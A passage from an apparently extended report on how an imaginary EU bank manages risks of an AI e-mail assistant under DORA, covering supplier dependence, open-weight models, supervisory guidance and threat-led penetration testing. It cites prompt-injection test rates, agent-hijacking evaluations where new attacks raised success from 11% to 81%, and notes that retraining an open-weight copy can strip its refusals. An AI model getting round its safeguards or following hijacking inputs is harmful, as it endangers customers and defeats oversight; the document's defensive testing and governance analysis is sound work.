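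The bank's main defence against silent changes is a fixed set of test e-mails that it sends every week, but small changes are hard to detect this way. Suppose hostile e-mails succeed 1.5% of the time, or three times in 200, and an unannounced change doubles the rate to 3%. There is still about a 15% chance that the next 200 attempts produce three successes or fewer, in which case the bank would notice nothing. If nothing has changed, there is about an 8% chance of six or more successes, which would look like a doubling. The bank would do better to combine several weeks of results before drawing a conclusion. Ordinary e-mails with known correct answers may reveal a change sooner, because the model gets most of them right and a run of errors stands out.

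Data about the bank can also reach companies it has never dealt with. OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to study how developers used its API website. In November 2025 an attacker used a phishing text message to get into Mixpanel's systems and exported data on OpenAI's customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 or 9 November (accounts differ). Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reports that Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November and that OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel.

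MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* lists names, e-mail addresses and approximate locations among the exposed data. According to OpenAI, the attacker did not get chats, API requests, passwords, keys or payment details. The harm was therefore limited, but an attacker could use a list of people with API accounts to send them fake messages from OpenAI and steal their keys. An audit report that excluded OpenAI's vendors would not have covered this risk. The bank should ask its supplier which vendors hold data about the bank's staff, as well as which handle customers' messages.

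A supplier may also have to withdraw a service with almost no notice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, for all customers. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the government gave no details of its security concern, but Anthropic understood it to involve a jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July.

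A promise of continuous service in the contract would not have kept those models running. MeriTalk notes that Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a bank using an older one could have continued. A bank that depended on Fable 5 would have needed another model it had already tested, or enough clerks to answer the mail for nearly three weeks. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A second American supplier may therefore be a less independent fallback than it looks.

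A replacement model can behave differently under the same prompts, even if it comes from the same supplier. Gemini 3 Pro resisted the competition's collected attacks much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. But old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is, as CAISI found in early experiments with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that new attacks raised the measured attack success rate from 11% to 81%. In another part of the work, repeated attempts raised it from 57% to 80%. The bank should run its old tests on a replacement to see what has changed, and then write new attacks for it.

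### Hosted or self-run

An organisation can avoid several of these problems by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, on its own machines. A foreign supplier can't switch off or change a copy the organisation already has. But the organisation then has to do much of the supplier's work itself.

| Matter | Hosted model | Self-run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The supplier decides when to change or retire it | The bank keeps it for as long as it wants |
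| Customers' messages | They go to the supplier | They can stay on the bank's machines |
| Filters around the model | The supplier runs some and may change them | The bank has to add its own |
| Repairs to serving software | The supplier makes them | The bank has to notice and install them |
| Enough computing power | The supplier provides it, within agreed limits | The bank has to buy or rent it |
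| Evidence after an incident | The bank's logs and whatever the supplier shares | All the logs and files that the bank has kept |

The bank would also have to check the downloaded files for tampering, just as a supplier should check its own. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that EU agencies are evaluating such models on secure infrastructure, and stresses that local use still requires testing, access controls and oversight. CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. An employee with access to the bank's copy could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

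Many people who run their own models neglect basic security. *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security*, by the security company F5, reports that a 293-day scan found 175,000 exposed machines running Ollama, a program for serving models. Almost half advertised that their models could call tools. Many of these machines may belong to hobbyists, but a bank employee could expose a test server in the same way.

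For the bank's assistant, a sensible compromise would be to rent the main model and keep a self-run one as a fallback. The fallback's answers might be clumsier, but it would still work if the supplier had to withdraw its service. The bank would have to maintain it all year for an emergency that might never come, which is a real burden for a small technical team.

### The bank's supplier assessment

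Suppose the bank has reviewed the hosted model. It marks an item as verified only if its own staff have checked it. It marks an item as attested if the supplier has stated it, with or without an auditor's support, and as unknown if the bank has no usable evidence.

| Item | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.5% of hostile test e-mails produce a bad draft | Verified | 200 attempts on one version |
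| The assistant answers ordinary e-mails acceptably | Verified | Clerks reviewed 300 answers |
| The fallback model can take over | Verified | The bank ran it for a full day |
| The version name always refers to the same weights | Attested | Supplier's documentation |
| The supplier does not train on the bank's data | Attested | Contract |
| The supplier deletes prompts after 30 days | Attested | Contract |
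| The supplier controls its employees' access | Attested | Audit report that excludes outside vendors |
| The bank has a full list of vendors that hold its data | Attested | Supplier's list |
| Those vendors protect the data well | Unknown | – |
| Filters and serving software are the same as on the test date | Unknown | – |
| The model has no backdoor | Unknown | – |
| No government order will interrupt the service | Unknown | – |

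Rival suppliers would probably leave similar gaps, so the bank is unlikely to resolve the unknown items by choosing another supplier, but it can limit the harm they could cause. The ledger check stops an unjustified fee refund whether the cause is an injection, a backdoor or a faulty update, and the limit on case notes likewise works regardless of the cause. The bank should also date the verified items and repeat the first two tests whenever the supplier announces a new version.

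## What does DORA require of financial firms that depend on AI suppliers?

Much of what the bank knows about its model supplier comes from their contract. If the bank is in the EU, the law sets many of its terms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554) has applied since January 2025 and governs how financial firms manage the risks of information and communication technology (ICT). It has no separate rules for AI, so a rented language model comes under the same articles as a rented database.

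### Which firms and services DORA covers

DORA applies to 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers, payment companies, investment firms, trading venues and crypto-asset service providers. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, says DORA aims to ensure these firms can withstand, respond to and recover from ICT disruption. Small and medium-sized insurance brokers are exempt, and other small firms have lighter duties because many of the rules apply in proportion to a firm's size and risk.

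DORA makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for ICT risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge of it up to date (full text on EUR-Lex). A bank's directors therefore can't leave an AI assistant entirely to the IT department.

DORA defines an ICT service as a digital or data service provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A hosted model clearly fits this definition, since the bank sends it text every day and the supplier's machines send text back. Free services count too, so if an employee accepts the terms of a free chatbot and uses it for the bank's work, the bank has probably acquired another ICT supplier without knowing it.

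It is less clear whether a downloaded model counts as an ICT service. The developer provides a file once and may not know who took it, so on a natural reading there is no ongoing service unless the bank also buys support. The same is true of the open-source gateway library. Both still fall partly under DORA, because Article 8 requires the bank to identify all its ICT assets, map how they connect and update the inventory after every major change. If the bank runs its fallback model on rented cloud machines, the cloud company is an ICT supplier too.

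The automatic summaries in the payment software involve a longer chain of suppliers. The bank has a contract with the software vendor, and the vendor has one with whoever developed the model. The bank has to manage the risk from that developer through the vendor, which may be reluctant even to name the developer.

### Does the assistant support a critical or important function?

DORA's strictest rules on suppliers apply to services that support a critical or important function, meaning an activity whose failure would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. The firm decides which functions qualify, and its supervisor can challenge that decision.

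Refunding card fees may be more critical than it sounds, because some of the e-mails are formal complaints about payments, and EU payments law generally gives a bank 15 business days to answer those. If the assistant stopped for a day, the clerks would catch up, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026 lasted about 12 business days. A bank that relied on one of them and no longer had enough clerks to answer the mail would have come close to breaking the law.

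A firm has a motive to understate how important its functions are, because it can then negotiate more easily with the supplier. Suppose the bank is cautious and classifies the handling of payment complaints, which the assistant supports, as an important function.

### Checks before signing

Under Article 28, a firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations no matter how much work it outsources. Before signing a contract, the firm must assess the risks, carry out due diligence on the supplier and check for conflicts of interest. It may use only suppliers that meet appropriate information-security standards. If the contract covers an important function, the firm must also consider whether the supplier follows the most up-to-date and highest-quality standards.

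The bank's table of verified, attested and unknown items would be a reasonable start on due diligence. DORA doesn't forbid the bank from signing while some items are unknown, but the bank should be ready to explain to its supervisor why it accepted them.

The bank must also assess concentration risk, meaning dependence on one supplier, or several related ones, whose failure could endanger its critical or important functions. Article 29 focuses on suppliers that are hard to replace and on multiple contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. With AI, the overlap can be hard to see. For example, the assistant and the payment software's summaries might use the same developer's model under unrelated contracts. One outage would then stop both the drafts and the summaries the clerk sees.

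Once the bank finds such an overlap, it has to weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but it doesn't have to adopt one. DORA sets no limit on concentration and makes a multi-vendor strategy optional. A firm could therefore document its dependence on a single model thoroughly without reducing it.

For a supplier outside the EU, the bank must consider compliance with EU data-protection rules and how effectively the supplier's home country enforces the law. Neither check would have alerted the bank to the export controls that interrupted Anthropic's service.

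### Which contract terms will a large supplier accept?

Article 30 requires the whole contract to be in one written document that both sides can keep. Terms spread over several web pages, which the supplier can edit at any time, fit this requirement poorly. The article also lists terms that every ICT contract must include, and further terms for contracts that support critical or important functions. The table gives the main ones. Its last column, on bargaining, is a judgement because contracts between banks and model suppliers are rarely public.

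| Required term | Contracts it applies to | Probable response from a large model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Where the supplier processes and stores data, with notice of changes | All | Accept, perhaps at a higher price for processing only in the EU |
| Return of data when the contract ends | All | Accept |
| Help with incidents, free or at a price fixed in advance | All | Accept, but argue about what counts as an incident |
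| Cooperation with the firm's supervisors | All | Accept |
| Precise performance targets | Important functions | Accept for uptime and speed, refuse for the quality of answers |
| Notice of developments that could materially affect the service | Important functions | Accept for the retirement of a model, resist for changes to filters |
| Unrestricted access, inspection and audit | Important functions | Offer audit reports or a joint audit with other customers |
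| Participation in threat-led penetration tests | Important functions | Negotiate hard over scope |
| A transition period after termination | Important functions | Accept, unless a government order prevents it |

Audit rights are likely to be the hardest of these to agree. An inspector at the supplier's offices could check who can open customers' prompts and whether the supplier deletes them after 30 days. That would let the bank move two items in its assessment from attested to verified. But the inspector couldn't find a backdoor by visiting a data centre, so audit rights are mainly useful for checking how the supplier handles data.

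Under DORA, a firm and its supplier may agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other customers. Delegated Regulation 2024/1773, which supplements DORA, also allows joint audits and outside certificates. For an important function, though, a firm may not rely on certificates alone indefinitely, so the supplier needs to offer more than its SOC 2 report.

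Suppliers' performance targets usually cover the share of the month that a service is available, not the quality of its answers. For 56.5 hours in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests while the service kept running, so the problem would not have counted against an uptime target. The bank could propose a target for the model's score on the bank's own test e-mails, with a right to end the contract if the score falls. A supplier might fairly object that the score also depends on the bank's system prompt.

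Silent changes are also a problem under Article 9, which requires the bank to record, test, assess and approve changes to its ICT systems. The bank can't approve a new filter that it hasn't heard about. A contract that fixes the model version and requires 60 days' notice before that version is retired would solve part of the problem. The supplier would probably still want to change its serving software and filters without asking, partly for good security reasons.

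If the supplier refuses a required term, the bank can't properly use the service for an important function. It could instead buy the same model through one of the largest cloud companies, which have standard DORA terms for banks. It could also run an open-weight model itself, or restrict the assistant to mail that doesn't matter much. The cloud route is probably the easiest for a small bank with little bargaining power, though it adds another company to the supply chain.

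### The register and the exit plan

Article 28 also requires firms to keep a register of all their ICT contracts and mark those for critical or important functions. They must report to their supervisor on new contracts at least once a year, and tell it in good time about any planned contract for such a function.

The register follows a common template, which includes the subcontractors that underpin services for important functions. The bank's entry for the payment software should therefore name the model developer if the summaries support complaint handling. European authorities use the registers to identify the suppliers that the financial system depends on. If many banks leave out the developers behind their software, the authorities will underestimate that dependence.

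The firm needs a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan for each important function. The plan must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in the quality of its service, and the end of the contract. Leaving the supplier must not disrupt the firm's business or cause it to breach regulatory requirements.

The bank has already run its fallback model for a day. A better test would run it for a full week, including the busiest day of the month, and have clerks compare its answers with the main model's. The fallback should have its own system prompt, and the bank needs to keep copies of the policy library, case notes and test e-mails outside the supplier's systems.

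### Ordinary yearly testing

Articles 24 and 25 require a testing programme for ICT systems. FMA's *Digital operational resilience testing*, a guide from Austria's financial supervisor, says a firm must run appropriate tests at least once a year on all systems that support critical or important functions. Larger changes, upgrades and incidents should also prompt tests. Testers can be internal or external, but they must be independent, and the firm must rank and fix the weaknesses they find.

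Article 25 of DORA lists vulnerability scans, source code reviews, network assessments, performance tests, end-to-end tests and penetration tests, among others. The FMA treats these as examples, so a firm doesn't have to do all of them. AI red-teaming isn't on the list, but a firm can include it. The FMA adds that DORA doesn't prescribe a testing standard and that Austria has no special accreditation for these testers, so a firm has to judge for itself whether a tester understands language models.

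An end-to-end test of the assistant should follow a complaint from the mailbox to the refund. A source code review can cover the refund tool and gateway library, but not the supplier's code. The bank would send its hostile e-mails as a separate exercise, and would get the supplier's permission first because many suppliers forbid attempts to defeat their safeguards.

A new model version surely counts as a larger change, so the bank should test again before deploying it. If the supplier changes a filter without notice, nothing triggers a test, so the bank still needs its weekly test e-mails.

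The FMA expects firms to keep their test plans, the rules for conducting tests, detailed results and proof that they fixed the weaknesses. For the assistant, the results should include the model version and success rate. Selected firms must also carry out a threat-led penetration test under Articles 26 and 27.

### BaFin's reading across an AI system's life

Germany's supervisor, BaFin, has gone further than most in applying these duties to AI. Its *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025) is a 38-page guide covering governance, development, testing, operation and decommissioning, with separate material on cloud services and on cyber and data security. Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI* (2025) notes that the guide is aimed particularly at banks and larger insurers. The guide also includes a case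 study of an institution running an assistant based on a large language model, according to Mondaq's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI*.

BaFin's guidance is expressly non-binding, as PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* explains. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) nevertheless summarises it as a duty to embed AI fully in a firm's existing arrangements for ICT governance, testing and suppliers, which is a little strong for guidance. But DORA itself is binding, and a German bank would need a good reason to depart from its supervisor's reading of it.

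BaFin's stages are useful because an AI project often gets most of its scrutiny just before launch. At the imaginary bank, governance would mean that a named manager owns the assistant and the directors understand what it can do with money. In development, the bank should treat the system prompt like program code. One added sentence can change which customers get refunds, so a second person should review each change and the team should keep the old version. During operation, edits to the policy library need the same controls, though staff outside the IT department may not think of them as changes to an ICT system.

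Decommissioning is the easiest stage to neglect. When the bank retires the assistant, it has to cancel the supplier key, remove the refund tool's account, revoke the mailbox token and decide what to do with the memory notes. If the bank forgets to revoke a token, a thief could use it, as thieves did with Drift's tokens. The vendor of the payment software may also hold copies of customers' e-mails.

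### How European authorities supervise critical suppliers

DORA also gives European authorities some direct power over suppliers. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets, can designate an ICT supplier as critical. This designation concerns the supplier's importance to the whole financial system and is a separate decision from a bank's classification of its own functions.

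Under Article 31, the ESAs consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services and the importance of the firms that use it. They also look at how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors, and how hard it would be to replace.

The first list of designated suppliers, from November 2025, has 19 companies: Accenture, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, FIS, Google Cloud, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, Microsoft, NTT Data, Oracle, Orange, SAP and Tata Consultancy Services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but banks can rent AI models from several of the companies that are.

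For each critical supplier, a European Supervisory Authority (ESA) acts as lead overseer. It can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €1 million a day, or about €180 million in total. The penalty doesn't apply to a supplier that rejects a recommendation, but national supervisors can then, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of the service, which would hurt those firms as well as the supplier.

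The overseer's reach outside the EU is also uncertain. Some of the listed providers are EU subsidiaries of foreign groups, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. An EU subsidiary may have little say over software that its parent company's engineers write in the US.

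AI developers may join the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, the ESAs' joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) describes the same signal from the regulators. But the officials announced no designation and gave no timetable. Business Quarter paraphrases Andries rather than quoting him, so the exact wording carries little weight.

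The companies' interest in designation is plausible. Suppliers can apply for it under DORA, and a developer might prefer one official overseer to separate questions from hundreds of banks. Designation would also help a developer sell to cautious institutions.

The developers' absence from the list is unsurprising. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, but Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said most current uses involve limited autonomy. Banks can use AI widely without relying on it for critical functions, and many reach the models through a cloud company that is already on the list. As banks give more work to agents, the case for designating developers directly will get stronger.

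The imaginary bank would benefit if its model supplier were designated, because the overseer might learn about a weakness that the supplier would never show an individual customer. The designation would change little in the bank's contract, and the bank would still need its register, tests and exit plan.

### What supervisors have found and demanded in 2026

Banks' control of their suppliers is still incomplete. In Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (March 2026), a supervisor urges banks to close their remaining gaps promptly and announces a campaign of on-site inspections of how they manage ICT suppliers. The surrounding discussion also mentions business continuity planning, through which a bank would find out whether its exit plan works.

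The first annual DORA report attributes about a third of ICT failures to suppliers, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). The ECB attributes about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to them, according to *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two figures measure different things, so they don't conflict. The ECB also found that malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major incidents, so a bank that prepares for hostile e-mails but not for a supplier's faulty update overlooks a common kind of failure.

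On 7 July 2026 the ECB wrote to the 110 banks it supervises directly and asked for plans to deal with cyber threats from AI. The letter described the new models as a "long-term shift in the threat landscape rather than a temporary phenomenon" (quoted in The Star, *ECB presses banks on AI defence plans*, 2026). The banks had until 31 October to submit plans covering immediate priorities and longer-term measures (Linklaters, *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, 2026).

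This demand mainly concerns attackers who use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to find software flaws very quickly, and a bank with no AI systems would face the same threat. For the imaginary bank, the most relevant question is how fast it can patch the gateway library and serving software after someone publishes a flaw. The plan should also name who can waive the cooldown on new packages for an urgent fix.

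In the letter, the ECB (2026) also postponed its yearly IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections and other supervisory work case by case. The ECB will get its usual data five months later, but that seems reasonable if banks' ICT risk staff use the extra time for urgent repairs.

Banks can't make all these repairs themselves, because they can install a supplier's patch only after the supplier has written it. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls in December for the authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies. DORA's powers over critical suppliers may matter more here than another letter to banks.

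Supervisors are also asking about banks' own use of AI. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays an October Reuters report that the questions cover agents, Chinese-built models and recovery plans. The imaginary bank should expect to explain why its assistant can draft refunds and who can stop it.

Dependence on a few suppliers worries the authorities because the risks extend beyond any one bank. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned on the same day as the ECB's letter that the concentration of leading AI providers outside the EU creates strategic dependence and geopolitical risk. In November the ECB again addressed the wider effects of AI on financial stability in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). A bank's fallback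 model offers little protection against a shock that sends every other bank to the same fallback supplier.

More detailed expectations may follow. The ESAs are working with national authorities to clarify what they expect of financial firms on frontier models, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

### What Article 15 of the AI Act adds

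The EU's AI Act is a separate law that applies across industries. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality, none of which DORA mentions by name. This duty under Article 15 falls mainly on whoever provides the high-risk system, which can be the bank if it builds one for its own use.

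The imaginary bank's assistant probably isn't high-risk, because answering complaints and drafting fee refunds are not on the Act's list. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the list, so Article 15 would become relevant if the bank later let the assistant judge loan applications.

Article 15 of the AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the date to plan for is now 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws. Transparency rules were among the obligations that began in August 2026, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) had reported they would be. DORA has no such delay, so a bank with a high-risk system already has to secure and test it as an ICT system.

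## How does a threat-led penetration test under DORA work?

The secret attack at the centre of a threat-led penetration test (TLPT) usually takes about three months, but the whole exercise can take more than a year.

Article 26 of DORA, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022), covers who must test, how often and on which systems. Article 27, *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT* (European Union, 2022), covers the testers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) contains most of the detail. It took effect on 8 July 2025, according to the National Law Review.

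### From CBEST to DORA

Threat-led penetration testing is older than DORA. UK regulators have run a similar programme, CBEST, for the country's most important financial firms since 2014, judging by the tenth anniversary noted in the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). The ECB published its own framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018, and national authorities could choose whether to adopt it. DORA then made the tests compulsory for selected firms and required the detailed rules to follow TIBER-EU.

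The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that the law covers what a firm must do and TIBER-EU covers how to do it. Only the law is binding, and it takes precedence if the two differ.

The ECB revised TIBER-EU in early 2025 to match the new rules. Its *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) lists the changes, which include strict deadlines, advice on judging the quality of testing companies, and the renaming of the "White Team" as the control team. The revision also made purple teaming compulsory, an exercise in which attackers and defenders work together. This is probably the most useful change, because defenders can ask the attackers why a particular step went unnoticed.

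### Which firms must test

The delegated regulation lists the firms that must normally test. They include central securities depositories, which record who owns shares and bonds, and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers so that a trade goes through even if one side fails.

| Type of firm | When it must normally test |
|---|---|
| Bank | It is systemically important, globally or for the EU or one of its countries, or is part of such a bank |
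| Payment institution | It handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the past two years |
| Electronic money institution | It passed the same threshold, or had more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding, in each of the past two years |
| Central securities depository or central counterparty | Always |
| Electronic trading venue | In each of the past two years, it had the largest national market share in a class of instruments, or more than 5% of EU turnover in one |
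| Insurer | It passes a first set of size thresholds and at least one higher threshold |

For insurers, the first set of thresholds is €1.5 billion in gross premiums, €10 billion in technical provisions (money set aside for claims) and, for those that sell life insurance, 3.5% of the national total of assets. The higher thresholds are €3 billion, €30 billion and 10%.

An authority can exempt a firm of a listed type if its impact and ICT risk don't justify a test. It can also require a test from a firm of another type, such as a large crypto-asset company. In both cases, it considers how easily other firms could replace the firm's services, how complex its systems are and how well it detects attacks. Suppose the imaginary bank is systemically important in its own country and the ECB supervises it directly, which means it has to test.

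A firm must test at least every three years, unless its authority asks for more or fewer tests. The ECB says this interval was chosen because of the cost and resources required. Austria's supervisor, the FMA, gives the first window as 17 January 2025 to 16 January 2028 in its *DORA* guidance. A bank under the ECB's direct supervision can also volunteer for a TIBER-EU test, but the ECB won't count it towards the DORA requirement.

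### Why the test uses live systems

Article 26 requires testers to attack the live systems behind several or all of a firm's critical or important functions. An ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation, whereas a real attacker can also exploit the firm's staff and procedures.

Suppose a tester phones the bank's helpdesk, poses as a clerk with a lost phone and gets a new password. The tester logs in at two in the morning and finds a spreadsheet with the password to a payment server. A copy of the payment system would not include the helpdesk or the spreadsheet, and nobody would be watching it at night. Even if the bank found every bug in the copy, it would not know whether its staff would stop this attack.

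### Who takes part

The TLPT authority oversees the test. The ECB is the authority for banks it supervises directly, and it may assign the work to a national team. The authority appoints a test manager and at least one alternate, who approve the main documents and check that the firm follows the rules. The firm runs the test and is responsible for its safety.

A control team within the firm manages the test. Its lead needs access to the board and enough authority to make quick decisions. The team should be as small as possible, but at least one member has to be in a position to hear when the security staff detect something.

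The control team hires a threat intelligence provider, an outside company that studies who might attack the firm and how. The control team also selects the testers, or red team. The blue team, which doesn't know about the test, can include suppliers' staff as well as the firm's own. People who know about the test use a code name for it to keep it secret. At the bank, the board would know about the test, but the night security shift manager would not.

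The ECB describes the test as both a learning experience for the bank and a tool for supervisors. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities to keep test managers out of ordinary supervision of the same firm during the test. But the bank's regular supervisors assess the results and the plan to fix the weaknesses found, which gives the bank a motive to choose an easy test. The main safeguard against this is that the authority has to approve the test's scope.

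### Phases and deadlines

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Project plan and other initial documents | 3 months from the authority's notification |
| Scope document | 6 months from the notification |
| Threat intelligence | No fixed limit, but usually about 4 weeks |
| Active attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Testers' report | 4 weeks from the end of the attack |
| Defenders' report and joint replay of the attack | 10 weeks from the end of the attack |
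| Summary of findings and remediation plan | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete |

A firm that used all the time allowed and ran a 12-week attack would take about 60 weeks, or nearly 14 months. That excludes time spent waiting for the authority's approval or writing the detailed attack plan.

#### Preparation and scope

The scope document lists all the firm's critical or important functions and gives a reason for including or leaving out each one. For each included function, it names the supporting systems, any outside supplier that runs them, and the preliminary flags. A flag is a goal for the testers, such as gaining the ability to release a large payment. The firm's management body must approve the document before the authority does.

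The firm has to consider how much each function matters to its own business and to other firms, and how easily something else could replace it. The imaginary bank would almost certainly include payments in the test. It has also classified payment complaints as an important function, but a few days of late replies would hardly threaten financial stability. If the authority accepted its reasons, the bank could therefore leave out complaints, which would also exclude the AI assistant.

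Before the testing phase begins, the control team assesses what could go wrong and consults the test managers. It must consider damage by the defenders as well as by the testers. For example, a security engineer who believes the attack is real might disconnect a payment server in the middle of the day.

#### Threat intelligence and scenarios

The threat intelligence provider first looks at what an outsider could learn about the firm. It searches for staff passwords, web addresses that resemble the firm's own, vulnerable software, revealing posts by employees and, where relevant, ways into the building. It then identifies likely attackers and proposes scenarios based on their motives and methods.

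The control team lead selects at least three scenarios, which together must cover a loss of availability, integrity and confidentiality. One scenario may be based on a possible future threat, even an invented one, but the others must reflect current intelligence.

The bank might choose three scenarios: a criminal group uses a clerk's password to make false payments, another group locks the payment servers and demands a ransom, and a foreign intelligence service reaches customer records through a software vendor. These would test different parts of the bank.

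#### The attack

The testers turn the scenarios into a detailed plan, which the control team and the authority must approve. It covers how the testers will get in, move through the firm's systems, reach the flags and get out. It also lists the methods they may use and sets ethical limits on deceiving staff. Blackmail, bribery and threats are forbidden.

The attack must last at least 12 weeks so the testers have time to attempt every stage. They can run the scenarios at the same time or one after another. They report to the control team and test managers at least once a week.

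If a security analyst at the bank notices the 2 a.m. login and starts an investigation, the control team has to contain the response without revealing the test, perhaps by stopping it before the bank reports a crime. The control team then proposes a way for the testers to continue in secret, which the test managers must approve.

If the attack can't continue in secret, the authority can, as a last resort, allow limited purple teaming. In "catch-and-release", for example, the defenders detect the testers and then let them resume. Time spent on limited purple teaming counts towards the 12 weeks. The bank can still lose official recognition of its test if there is a serious breach of secrecy, although it may finish the exercise for its own benefit.

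The testers may also discover a flaw that puts the bank in immediate danger. The ECB expects the control team to immediately tell the people who can repair it, while revealing no more about the test than necessary. The repair may block a promising attack route for the testers, but criminals could be using the same route.

#### Leg-ups

Testers sometimes get stuck. Real attackers can spend a year looking for a way into a bank and may break laws that testers have to obey. The control team can therefore give testers a leg-up when they have no reasonable alternative. A leg-up is information or access that lets them continue, such as a network diagram or an ordinary employee's account.

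Suppose testers have a 40% chance of getting into the bank within the time allowed. Without leg-ups, six tests in ten would end before anyone learned whether the bank could detect an intruder inside its network. A leg-up lets the testers examine the later defences even when they can't get past the first one.

The attack plan sets out the possible leg-ups agreed with the testers and the deadlines for providing them, and the testers' report lists the ones they used. Readers need that list to interpret the results. If testers reach the payment system from an account the bank gave them, they have shown a weakness in the bank's internal defences, but not that an outsider could get that far.

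#### Reports, replay and purple teaming

When the attack ends, the control team lead tells the blue team about the test. The testers then report which flags they reached, which methods worked or failed, and what weaknesses they found. The blue team reports which steps it detected, with the matching log entries. Comparing the two reports shows what the blue team missed.

The testers and defenders then replay the attack together. The defenders' report and the replay have the same ten-week limit, but both teams' reports should be ready before the replay, so the defenders need to finish writing well before the limit.

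In the purple teaming exercise, the two teams can go beyond the replay and discuss other attacks or try them on the live systems, including any that the testers failed to complete. If the testers never reached the bank's backup servers, for instance, they could now attack those servers while the defenders watch.

#### Remediation plan and attestation

The firm has to summarise the findings and write a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan describes the cause, the proposed repair and its priority, who is responsible, when they expect to finish, and the risk of leaving the weakness in place. The delegated regulation sets a deadline for the plan but none for the repairs, so supervisors have to judge whether the firm's dates are reasonable.

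The authority then issues an attestation that the firm followed the rules. The attestation records the dates, the functions in scope, any participating suppliers and the length of the attack, but not whether the attack succeeded. The ECB stresses that the test has no pass or fail result. A bank could get an attestation even if the testers captured every flag. It could also be refused one because its defenders knew about the test, even if they stopped every attack.

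The attestation also allows authorities in other EU countries to recognise the test, so a bank with branches in several countries doesn't have to repeat it in each. The bank's home authority decides which other authorities to involve. Those authorities have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign their own test managers.

### Who may carry out the attack

Article 27 requires testers to be of the highest suitability and reputation and to have expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must hold certification from an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They also need an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of testing, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

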